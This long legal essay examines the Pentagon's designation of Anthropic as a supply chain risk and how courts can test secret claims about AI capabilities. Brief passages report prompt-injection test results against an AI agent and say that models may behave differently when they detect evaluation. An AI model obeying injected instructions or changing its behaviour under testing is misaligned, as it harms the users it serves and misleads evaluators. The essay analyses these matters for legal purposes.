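Finally, section 4713 explicitly lets an agency delay notice when a security interest is urgent. The Pentagon emailed its notice on March 4, but Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination itself until March 19. Anthropic then responded, and on June 3 Hegseth declined to change his mind. Katsas concluded that the lack of earlier notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge."

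### What the statutes do not explain

The judges in both courts were bound by the same First Amendment and read the same social media post about the dispute, but they disagreed about why Hegseth acted.

The legal tests differed slightly. Lin required the government to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet. As Katsas stated the test, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. This difference matters because the evidence was ambiguous. In his February 26 statement, Amodei both publicly criticized the Pentagon and rejected its offer, so Hegseth could have been responding to either when he acted the next day.

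The timeline before that date seems to favor Katsas. On February 24, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it did not accept the new term, which suggests that accepting it would have prevented the designation. Lin inferred the opposite from the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract said. But government lawyers made that argument months afterwards, so it may not show what Hegseth would have done in February.

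Michael's memorandum supports Lin's view. He listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among his reasons for calling it a threat, but talking to reporters does not make a company more likely to withhold software. In the passage reprinted by Reason, Katsas discussed Hegseth's post but not this part of the memorandum, which suggests that Michael had two motives.

Michael's friendly email of March 4 can also support either side. It is hard to believe he would have been close to a deal with a suspected saboteur. But if the danger was that Claude would refuse lawful orders, a new contract might have removed it, so it was not odd to keep negotiating. The email therefore weakens the government's explanation in California more than the one that persuaded the D.C. Circuit.

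The judges also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw none, because the Pentagon controls when it installs new models and had not shown a particular need to act before hearing from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth had to act quickly, although he had let the Pentagon keep using Claude for up to six months. The best defense of this view is that he could immediately stop contractors from building Claude into more systems, whereas removing it overnight from systems already in use might have endangered troops. But this does not explain why Anthropic could not have had a few days to answer a four-page memorandum. Five weeks earlier, in *Hesai*, another panel of the same court had demanded a "particularized" reason for acting without notice.

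*Hesai* also bears on whether the missing notice did any harm. The court in that case refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Anthropic, by contrast, eventually saw the Pentagon's evidence and got a decision on its response. That difference matters, but Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" in February, and an official who has done that may be less open to persuasion than one who has not yet decided.

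The two rulings are easiest to compare on less intrusive measures, because both statutes use the same words. Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had considered alternatives and found only his statement that none would work. Katsas found it reasonable for Hegseth to avoid a detailed inquiry into alternatives. The judges disagreed on this point mainly because they expected different amounts of explanation from the Pentagon.

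The D.C. Circuit said that national security assessments call for "more deference." In California, the government asked Judge Lin to be "most deferential" to its predictions, a phrase that recalls *Baltimore Gas*, the nuclear waste case. She replied that even "maximum deference" could not help the government when officials had no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

Deference may have mattered less in Washington than the opinion suggests, though. Henderson had the same statute and record as her colleagues, and she dissented over the meaning of "manipulate." Since *Loper Bright*, judges must decide questions of statutory meaning for themselves. Once the majority decided that the word covered open restrictions, Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude established most of the risk, leaving little to defer on. The majority still deferred on whether excluding Anthropic was necessary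 and whether a milder measure would have worked.

### The best case for each result

The government's strongest argument is about reliability. A conventional program usually refuses a command because someone wrote a rule, which the buyer can find and ask the seller to remove. Claude refuses because of general principles it learned in training, and no one can list in advance every order it might decline. An officer planning an operation needs to know that a tool will work, and a refusal is a problem even if the company behind it meant well. On this view, the Pentagon did not need to prove that Anthropic was disloyal.

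America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* says Anthropic reportedly did not know about Claude's role in the Venezuela operation and thought the Pentagon might have broken its terms of service. If a supplier and its customer can disagree about the terms during a real operation, the customer has reason to worry about the next one. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) welcomed the ruling, arguing that the Pentagon should not have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

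The Pentagon also had a practical reason to do more than cancel its own contracts. Contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, and section 4713 allowed Hegseth to exclude it from those too. Lin doubted this explanation because Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum and ordinary procurement rules restrict subcontracting with companies the government has barred. It is still a sensible reason for a broader exclusion, and the government would have had a stronger case if Michael had included it in the memorandum.

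Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have bought from another company. Anthropic had offered to help with the switch, and neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to make it. If officials only wanted an AI model without usage limits, they did not need to declare Anthropic's model a danger to the country. The Yale Journal on Regulation reported that the Pentagon had invoked a rarely used security law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement.

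Congress appears to have expected officials to try other measures first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* argued that the 2018 law favors reducing risks and working with industry over outright bans. Just Security argued that Anthropic did not meet the definition in either statute.

The majority's reading is also very broad. All the leading AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other opaque models. If a trained refusal is enough to make a product a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI supplier and choose which ones to spare. Judge Contreras had objected to similarly broad reasoning in Xiaomi's case. CCIA fears that officials could use the law to pressure contractors during negotiations.

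The majority's supporters can fairly respond that Congress placed the word "maliciously" before only one of the verbs in section 4713, which implies that a person can commit some of the other acts without malice. The law also requires a finding that exclusion is necessary, so a trivial restriction should not be enough to justify it. But that safeguard works only if courts enforce it, and the majority asked for little evidence that Hegseth had considered alternatives.

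Lin's ruling is convincing on the government-wide ban and the order to private companies, which went far beyond any risk Michael had described. She had less evidence that Anthropic would have avoided a narrower exclusion if it had refused the contract quietly. The majority in Washington gave a plausible reason why the Pentagon would not want to rely on Claude, but weaker reasons why the Pentagon had to act before hearing from Anthropic or why no lesser measure would have been enough.

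### Where the litigation stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did a group of former national security officials and several Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

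Frazier (2026) criticized the panel in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The case was still pending in mid-November, according to a summary of the D.C. Circuit docket. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

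The only reported appeal in the California case is the government's April 2 appeal to the Ninth Circuit against the preliminary injunction. Both sides agreed to put it on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment has since replaced that injunction, so the government would need to file a new appeal to challenge her August findings.

Both rulings apply for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Other agencies cannot enforce the president's ban, but they can still choose a different AI supplier for lawful reasons. Defense contractors can use Claude in their work for other customers.

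## How can a court test a claim about AI capabilities, especially a secret one?

A judge can test much of a capability claim without deciding how dangerous an AI model is, by asking what officials tested, whether other tools can do the same thing, and whether the restriction would make much difference. Judge Lin could examine the Pentagon's sabotage theory because Anthropic had explained under oath how it delivers Claude, and the government offered nothing to contradict it. This would have been much harder if the Pentagon had relied on a classified test report that Anthropic's engineers could not read.

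### Letting the judge read secret evidence

The simplest procedure is in camera, ex parte review, in which the judge reads the classified evidence alone and the company argues from public information. The company can suggest questions for the judge to ask, but it cannot correct errors in the classified evidence because it has not seen it.

A judge who reads secret evidence alone can still notice that it does not support the claim. The Ninth Circuit described an example from 1995 in *Al Haramain Islamic v. U.S. Dep't of Treasury*. The government had used secret evidence against long-time residents whom it called a threat to national security. The file linked them to a foreign group that had engaged in terrorism, but it contained nothing about their own actions. A judge could similarly notice that a secret report on Heron Labs concerned an older model, but she would be less likely to notice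 that the testers had set the model up wrongly.

The charity in *Al Haramain* had to guess why the Treasury had frozen its assets, though officials did ask for a copy of the Koran. It correctly guessed that they objected to a $150,000 check to Chechens, but it also mistakenly thought they objected to its distributing Korans.

With an unclassified summary, the charity would have known what it had to answer. The Treasury had written a three-page summary in a different case, so the Ninth Circuit did not believe that writing another would overwhelm the agency. The judges accepted that a summary is much less useful than the evidence, and that officials sometimes cannot write one because the subject is secret. For Heron, a useful summary would at least include which version of the model the testers used and how many attempts they gave it.

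A lawyer with a security clearance can instead read the evidence itself, under a court order not to reveal it. The lawyer can find contradictions that would not appear in a summary, but usually cannot discuss them with the client. The lawyer may also not know enough about AI to see what is wrong with a test, so Heron would do better to request access for a cleared engineer too. Officials might refuse. The Ninth Circuit noted that the government can have good reasons to keep evidence even from people with clearances, and that a small group of lawyers in another case had disclosed military secrets.

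### What British special advocates can do

British courts use special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearances. Parliament introduced them in 1997 for deportation cases and extended secret hearings to civil lawsuits generally in 2013. A special advocate represents the interests of the party excluded from the secret hearing but does not work for that party. The advocate can talk to the party freely before reading the secret evidence, but afterwards needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them. In the secret hearing, the advocate can question witnesses and argue that the government should disclose more.

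An advocate who cannot ask the client about the evidence may miss an innocent explanation. In 2009 the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. But in *Tariq v. Home Office* (2011), which concerned an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance, the UK Supreme Court held that this minimum does not apply to every kind of case. An AI company that has lost government business might be closer to the officer than to someone under a control order.

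*Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury* (2013) is probably the most useful British case for a company. The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank because of Iran's nuclear program. The UK Supreme Court held a secret session at the government's request and found that the secret material made no difference. A majority then canceled the ban because the Treasury had not justified singling out this bank when others posed a similar risk. It could do so without rejecting the government's account of the nuclear threat.

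American courts have no general system of special advocates, although Congress lets the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court appoint outside lawyers to argue before it.

| Procedure | Who sees the secret evidence | What the company can answer |
|---|---|---|
| In camera, ex parte review | The judge | Only the public part of the case |
| Unclassified summary | The judge, usually | The allegations and any details in the summary |
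| Cleared lawyer or expert | The judge and the company's cleared representative | Most of the evidence, but with little help from the client |
| Special advocate | The judge and an independent lawyer | The allegations it knows about; the advocate challenges the rest |
| State secrets privilege | Often nobody outside the government | Whatever it can prove or dispute with other evidence |

### Reynolds and the accident report

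The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit altogether. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in a case about a plane crash. In October 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed in Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

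The Air Force refused to hand over the report, but offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified. The trial judge ordered officials to show him the report in private. When they would not, he treated negligence as proved and awarded damages.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the head of the department must formally claim the state secrets privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would reveal military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But if she concludes that military secrets are at stake, the privilege applies no matter how much the other side needs the evidence.

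Vinson wrote that judges could not leave control of the evidence to "the caprice of executive officers." He also held that if the circumstances show a reasonable danger, a judge should not insist on reading the document, even alone. The Supreme Court therefore upheld the claim without looking at the accident report. The widows later settled for 75 percent of the trial judge's award.

In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found on the internet that the Air Force had declassified the report. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says in *court will not revisit state secrets ruling based false record* that the investigators blamed errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, and that the secret project had nothing to do with the crash. Fisher told the Senate in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that the report contained no secret information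 about the equipment, and argued that the Supreme Court had been wrong to trust officials' description of a document it could have read.

The families sued to reopen the settlement and lost. In the Third Circuit's *Herring v. United States* (2005), Judge Ruggero Aldisert required proof of intentional fraud on the court. He found that the Air Force's claim could reasonably cover how the B-29 itself worked, so its officials had not necessarily lied. The report also named the squadron and said that the project needed a plane able to fly at 20,000 feet. Aldisert doubted that anyone could tell, 50 years later, which of these details might have interested a Soviet spy.

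That is a fair warning against judging old secrets by what seems harmless today. But Fisher's answer is persuasive on this point, because the Air Force could have blacked out such details and given the rest to the widows, who wanted to know why the engine had caught fire.

### When everyone already knows the secret

Abu Zubaydah, a detainee at Guantánamo Bay, said that the Central Intelligence Agency had tortured him at a secret site in Poland. He wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation. Journalists and others had already identified Poland as the location, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the government's claim of privilege in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that confirmation by former CIA insiders could damage the agency's relations with foreign intelligence services even if the public already suspected the truth.

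The justices disagreed about how to handle the rest of the testimony. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022), Justice Elena Kagan would have let the contractors describe Zubaydah's treatment without naming the country. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, thought code words and other familiar precautions would have worked. He objected to giving officials "utmost deference" on what must stay secret. Justice Clarence Thomas, who used that phrase approvingly, would have first asked whether Zubaydah needed the evidence.

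Wide press coverage of an AI capability therefore does not necessarily let a developer obtain the government's file. The developer should ask for the parts that do not reveal the secret, such as the date or settings of a test, and explain why it cannot prove its case without them.

The privilege can also hurt the government, because officials who withhold the only evidence that justifies a restriction may be unable to defend it. They would usually prefer to let the judge read the evidence privately. The greater danger for a developer is that officials will use the privilege selectively, for example by showing the judge a frightening test result while withholding messages that suggest a grudge against the developer.

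### What differs when the secret is about an AI model

The usual argument for deferring to expertise can favor the company when the claim is about what its model can do. Its engineers trained the model and may have run thousands of tests before officials saw it. But the government may know more about classified computer networks, foreign hackers' methods and the abilities of rival models it has tested in secret. A judge therefore needs to ask who knows more about each part of the claim.

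She also cannot simply believe the developer, which has a reason to call its model powerful when selling it and ordinary when fighting a restriction. Tests the company ran before the dispute are more trustworthy than a statement its lawyers prepared afterwards. If Heron told investors that its model could replace a team of expert hackers, it would have trouble convincing a judge that the model only finds trivial flaws.

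Outside testers that evaluate frontier models can help, such as METR, an American nonprofit, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The US government also has its own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. A judge would have more reason to defer to Commerce on a capability claim if CAISI had tested the model and reached the same conclusion. But CAISI's staff ultimately answer to the secretary who would sign an export restriction, so the judge would also want to know whether they finished their report before the secretary decided.

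Test results go out of date quickly. METR measures models by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the models can complete, and it has found that this time doubles in well under a year. A model that was uniquely capable when officials restricted it may have several equals by the time of a hearing. The restricted model may also become more capable without retraining if someone gives it better tools or more time to work.

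Limiting review to the administrative record, as the APA does, can keep out news that a rival has since released an equally capable model. The judge can still consider such news when deciding whether an injunction would do harm, or can send the matter back and tell the agency to test again.

### How a test can be wrong

A test can understate what a model can do if the testers give the model poor instructions, too few attempts or no access to ordinary hacking software. In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, reported on tests of whether hidden instructions could make an AI agent carry out an attacker's commands. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time, but the best of the new attacks the testers wrote for that particular model worked 81 percent of the time. A judge who saw only the first figure would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the agent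 was.

A model may also refuse a task it can do, or behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. Developers and outside testers have found passages in models' written reasoning about the possibility that they might be under evaluation. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, unless the testers tried hard to get a high one.

A test can overstate ability too. The answers may have been in the model's training data, or the practice network may have lacked the alarms and security staff that protect a real one. Breaking into a replica of a power company's network does not show that a model could cause a blackout.

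Heron's model broke into the replica in nine of twenty government tests, or 45 percent. If each test was a separate attempt under the same conditions, the model's true success rate could plausibly be between about 26 and 66 percent. If a rival's model succeeded seven times out of twenty, the difference could easily be chance and would not justify restricting only one of the models.

But the same 45 percent may understate the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 45 percent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 95 percent of the time. The attempts probably would not be independent, though, since whatever stopped the model once might stop it again. An expert could explain both points to a judge in a few minutes, and she could understand them without deciding whether Heron is a threat.

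### Taking a capability claim apart

The Commerce Department's case against Heron becomes easier to examine once the judge separates the test from the conclusions that officials drew from it.

She would first ask whether the testers used the version that Heron sells, with its usual safeguards, or a version without them. A test without safeguards makes sense if officials fear that someone will steal the model's weights. It proves less about what a foreigner with an ordinary account could do, unless officials can show that the user could get around the safeguards.

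The next issue is how much the model adds to tools that people already have. The best evidence would compare similar people attempting the same attack with Heron's model, a rival's model and ordinary software. Suppose novices succeed 4 percent of the time with ordinary software, 30 percent with the rival's model and 34 percent with Heron's. Heron's model would make novices much more dangerous than ordinary software does, but restricting it would make little difference while the rival's stays available. If the rival's figure were 5 percent, the government would have a much stronger case.

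Officials then have to say who would misuse the model. A skilled foreign intelligence service may gain little from a tool that mainly helps beginners, while a criminal gang may gain a lot. The government's secret sources matter most on this question, and Heron can contribute least. A judge could still check whether the model would help the group described in the intelligence report.

Finally, she would consider how well the restriction addresses the danger. Heron's ban applies to foreigners, but a foreign spy could open an account through an American front company. The ban might still slow him down, and officials don't have to prove that it would stop everyone. But they should be able to explain why it would work better than checking customers' identities or switching off the hacking functions.

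Some of this evidence may not exist, particularly in the first days of an emergency. A judge could reasonably let officials act on a worrying preliminary test while they run a better one. The lack of a better test becomes harder to excuse as the weeks pass, especially if Heron has offered officials access to the model.

### The secret weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms.

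According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) had already warned on December 2 that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The next day, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

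The announcement led to no court case, and the companies and the government agreed about the danger. But if the Commerce Department later cited these discoveries to stop another company from releasing a similar model, that company would have to answer a claim about a mathematical attack it had never seen.

Whitehouse's confirmation would help the government somewhat, but his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, not made it independently. He did not explain publicly how the agency had checked it. The two companies' separate discoveries are stronger evidence that the weaknesses are real.

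A court might be able to test the claim without learning the secret. If the attack can read encrypted messages in a reasonable time, an independent expert could encrypt a message with a new key and ask the government to read it. Success would be strong evidence that the attack works. This test would not work if the attack was still too slow to use in practice, although the government could perhaps demonstrate it on a smaller key. Few capability claims are this easy to check, because a demonstration can be too harmful to request, as with a claim that a model would cause a blackout.

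Proving that the weaknesses exist would not show whether the restriction was sensible. Officials described the urgency differently. Martin reported that the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, but that the NSA and two other agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. These statements are compatible if the danger comes from a few governments that are storing encrypted messages to read later. A judge would need to know whether officials had that danger in mind, because keeping a model from the public would do little to stop a foreign state that has its own models.

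Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do this research, and argued that testing models for such abilities gives defenders time to act. Both companies have an interest in being free to continue, but the argument is still a good one. An order to stop testing might have left the weaknesses for someone else to find. The companies themselves, though, restricted access to the findings and strengthened their models' safeguards, so they plainly thought some limits on access were worthwhile.

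### When the claimed harm is enormous

Officials who cannot show that a disaster is likely can still argue that it would be so terrible that a small chance is enough. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when it upheld the convictions of 11 Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Vinson, who wrote *Reynolds* two years later, borrowed a test from Judge Learned Hand of the appeals court, under which courts ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies the restriction on speech.

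In mathematical terms, a restriction passes if the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size, is greater than the cost of the restriction:

*P × G > C*

Neither Hand nor Vinson put numbers into the test in *Dennis*. The figures below are invented and assume that banning foreigners from Heron's model would cost the company and its customers $300 million.

| Claimed harm | Claimed chance of it | Chance × harm | Smallest chance that would justify the ban |
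|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2 percent | $200 million | 3 percent |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 percent | $1 billion | 0.03 percent |
| $100 trillion | 0.001 percent | $1 billion | 0.0003 percent |

The ban fails in the first row and passes in the other two, even though the disasters there are much less likely. In the last row, a chance of three in a million would be enough for the ban to pass. A judge could not determine by any test of Heron's model whether the chance was three in a million or one in a million. Once officials claim a large enough harm, the result depends on a number that nobody can check. The "disparity of risk" in the *Progressive* case over the hydrogen bomb article raised the same difficulty.

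The formula also leaves out whether the restriction works. A court should count only the danger that the ban would remove. If spies could easily use a rival's model instead, the ban might reduce the chance of disaster by only a twentieth. In each of the last two rows, it would then prevent an expected $50 million of harm at a cost of $300 million, so it would fail the test.

The comparison is even less favorable to the government if a narrower measure is available. If switching off the hacking functions for foreigners would prevent $40 million of the harm and cost $20 million, the full ban would prevent only $10 million more and cost another $280 million.

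These corrections do not fully solve the problem. An official could still justify the ban in the last row by putting the chance of disaster at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000. So courts also need to ask what the probability is based on. They could require officials to describe, step by step, how someone would use the model to cause the disaster, and to support the steps with some evidence that the court can test. In *Junger*, the encryption case, the Sixth Circuit similarly wanted harms that were real and not just conjectural.

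Judges should also consider whether a ban could itself cause enormous harm. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs power networks, a ban might keep it from the engineers who would fix them. An official who multiplies a tiny chance of attack by a vast loss should do the same for a tiny chance that the ban leaves a fatal flaw undiscovered. The two estimates may be equally speculative, and if so, the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the ban.

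The Supreme Court has since moved away from *Dennis* for political speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Applying such a strict rule to AI could be dangerous, because a model might help someone prepare an attack for months before anybody noticed. A court could instead allow restrictions based on a distant danger, but keep them short when the evidence is weak and require better evidence for each renewal. Officials would then have a reason to run the missing tests.

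## Have the government's security claims usually turned out to be sound?

Nobody can say what share of the government's security claims have been sound, because most are never tested publicly. In several well-known cases, courts accepted claims that later proved false or badly overstated. Officials have also been right, sometimes after judges doubted them, but those cases are harder to find. This record is a good reason for judges to check the facts behind a claim, but it is much less helpful for deciding how far to trust a forecast.

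### The evidence behind Hirabayashi and Korematsu

In February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt let military commanders remove anyone they chose from designated areas. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, put people of Japanese ancestry under a curfew and then removed more than 110,000 of them, most of whom were American citizens.

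In 1943 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction of Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, for breaking the curfew. The next year it upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, a welder in California, for staying in a forbidden area, by six votes to three. In both cases the Court accepted the military's judgment that it could not quickly separate loyal people from disloyal ones. Justice Robert Jackson objected in *Korematsu* that the Court had only General DeWitt's "unsworn, self-serving statement, untested by any cross-examination."

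In the early 1980s, researchers found documents in government archives that undermined the government's account. In the first version of his official report, DeWitt had written that officials could not tell the loyal from the disloyal however much time they had. Government lawyers, however, were telling the Supreme Court that officials had too little time to do so. The War Department had DeWitt change the passage and destroyed the original copies, but missed one.

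DeWitt also reported signals from the shore to enemy ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated such reports and found nothing to support them. A naval intelligence officer who had studied Japanese Americans recommended dealing with suspects one by one. A Justice Department lawyer warned his superiors that keeping the officer's recommendation from the Court might amount to suppressing evidence.

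A federal judge in San Francisco threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1984, and the Ninth Circuit threw out Hirabayashi's convictions in 1987. Congress apologized in 1988 and paid compensation to survivors.

The justices could have caught much of this by asking for reports from the FBI and the FCC, which knew more than DeWitt about radio signals. They didn't need to know more about Japanese spies than the army did. But the reports could not have disproved DeWitt's forecast, because he had framed it so that no evidence could count against it. He wrote in 1942 that the lack of sabotage so far was "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken."

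### Griswold changes his mind

Solicitor General Erwin Griswold argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971 and lost. In a 1989 *Washington Post* article, he wrote that he had seen no sign that publishing them had endangered the country. He complained of massive overclassification and thought the officials responsible were mainly worried about embarrassment.

This is unusually good evidence because the newspapers published, so the prediction could be compared with what happened. But the test was incomplete, because Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the study, had kept from the newspapers the volumes on peace negotiations, which contained some of the material Griswold had told the justices was dangerous. Griswold was also writing mainly about records of past events. He made an exception for details of weapons systems, which are closer to what officials fear an AI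 model might reveal.

### When officials were right

The most serious harm from a court's distrust of the government may have come before the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2000, the government admitted errors in about 75 applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists. The court then tightened the rules that separated intelligence investigators from criminal ones. In August 2001, FBI officials cited those rules when they kept criminal investigators out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack an airliner two weeks later.

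In 2002 an appeals court suggested that the rules may have contributed to the FBI's missed chances to anticipate the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission found that the FBI officials had misunderstood the rules, which did not require them to keep the criminal investigators out. The surveillance court's distrust probably did some harm, but the court had become distrustful because the FBI had given it false information.

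In the more recent case of TikTok, judges blocked the 2020 ban partly because the evidence about the company itself was thin. In December 2022 TikTok's owner, ByteDance, admitted that employees had obtained American journalists' user data while trying to identify the journalists' sources. Officials had been right that ByteDance staff could misuse Americans' data, although there was no public evidence that these employees were working for the Chinese government.

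Officials' fears about Kaspersky's antivirus software also had some basis. In 2017 the company acknowledged that its software had copied secret American hacking code from a home computer three years earlier. It said it had deleted the code. Whether Russian intelligence obtained any of it through the company remains disputed.

The telephone cases show that a forecast can be right about an adversary but only weakly support a restriction. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into several major phone companies. The break-ins fit the FCC's view of what Beijing wanted from American networks. But the hackers got in through weaknesses at American carriers, so expelling China Telecom did not keep them out.

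In the 1990s, officials correctly predicted that criminals would use strong encryption. Ransomware gangs, for example, use it to lock up their victims' files. But the government's export controls on strong encryption also created a security risk. To comply with them, American companies built deliberately weak encryption for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using it.

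Officials sometimes underestimate threats too. In 2008 Justice Antonin Scalia opposed letting prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention in court, and pointed out that at least 30 prisoners the military itself had released had returned to fighting. American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War and overestimated it before the 2003 invasion. A judge therefore cannot correct for official error by assuming that every threat is smaller than the government claims.

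### Why nobody can simply count

If officials restrict a product and no attack follows, the restriction may have worked or there may never have been a threat. The best evidence comes from the few cases in which a court refuses to defer and everyone can see what happens next. Even then, any harm may be secret or take years to appear.

It can take decades to learn that a security claim was false. The evidence against DeWitt took about 40 years to come out, and the accident report in *Reynolds* took even longer. Proof that a claim was sound may never come out, since an agency that has stopped a spy may not want to reveal how. It is hard to know whether more false claims or more sound ones remain unidentified.

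Court cases are also a poor sample of the government's security claims. Suppose officials make 1,000 claims, 900 of them sound. Companies sue over 50, mostly the weakest, and win 30. The government has lost 60 percent of its cases even though 90 percent of its claims were sound. Court records can instead make the government's claims look sounder than they are if companies with strong cases settle because they cannot afford to fight or need the government's goodwill.

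### What researchers have measured

Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005), in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, tested the common belief that judges give in to the government during wars. They collected all 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases the Supreme Court decided from its 1941 through 2001 terms, 23 percent of which it decided during a war.

*The Effect of War on the Supreme Court* compares wartime cases with peacetime ones, matched on how liberal the Court was, how important the case was, how the lower court had ruled and when the justices decided it. In cases unrelated to the war, people claiming a violation of their rights were about ten percentage points less likely to win in wartime. This is a large effect, since such people had won about 49 percent of the time since 1953. The effect was consistent during the Second World War and small during Vietnam.

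In cases that arose from a war, however, it made no detectable difference whether the war was still going on. Epstein and colleagues suggest that in such cases the justices ask whether Congress authorized the action instead of weighing liberty against security. *Ex parte Endo*, which the Court decided on the same day as *Korematsu*, fits this explanation. The justices ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, whose loyalty the government conceded, because nobody had authorized the detention of loyal citizens.

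Only 62 cases arose from a war, so this second finding is much less certain. Even if half of them came during a war and half afterwards, the success rates would have to differ by roughly 25 percentage points to confidently rule out chance, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in ordinary cases. They also did not try to measure whether the government's claims were true. A court can rule for the government more often in wartime because it has become too trusting, or because the dangers are greater.

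Cases under the Freedom of Information Act seem to offer a more direct test. Anyone can request government records under this law, but agencies may withhold properly classified ones. In 1974 Congress told judges to decide these disputes afresh and allowed them to read the records privately. Perlin (2020) explains that in practice courts accept an official's sworn explanation if it is "logical and plausible," a standard critics call "super-deference." *[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion* (Mart and Ginsburg, 2014) examines this deference in the context of the security agencies' growth since the Second World War.

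A government win under this standard means that the court found the official's prediction believable, not that releasing the document would have done harm. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, made up of officials from several agencies, reviews the documents themselves when people appeal a refusal to declassify them. It has released some or all of the withheld text in most of the documents it has decided. Many of these documents were decades old by then, so keeping them secret may have been right at first. But the panel's members are also security officials, so it is hard to blame the result on judges' inexperience.

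### The litigation of 2025 and 2026

Courts normally apply a "presumption of regularity," meaning they assume officials acted properly and in good faith. Many judges have questioned it during President Trump's second term. McSwane, Rebala and Astudillo (2026) reviewed hundreds of cases for ProPublica's *Federal Judges Chastise Trump's Justice Department for “Unlawful,” “Unethical” and “Unseemly” Conduct* and found more than 40 in which judges mentioned the presumption while criticizing government lawyers.

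In September 2025, Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) listed just over 35 cases in which judges distrusted what the government told them. By October 2026 the count had reached 112, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (2026). Most of these cases don't involve security. In one that does, a judge called the president's grounds for sending the National Guard to Portland "simply untethered to the facts." In another, a judge found that officials had misrepresented several studies to justify the military's ban on transgender troops, though the Supreme Court had already let the ban take effect while lawsuits continued.

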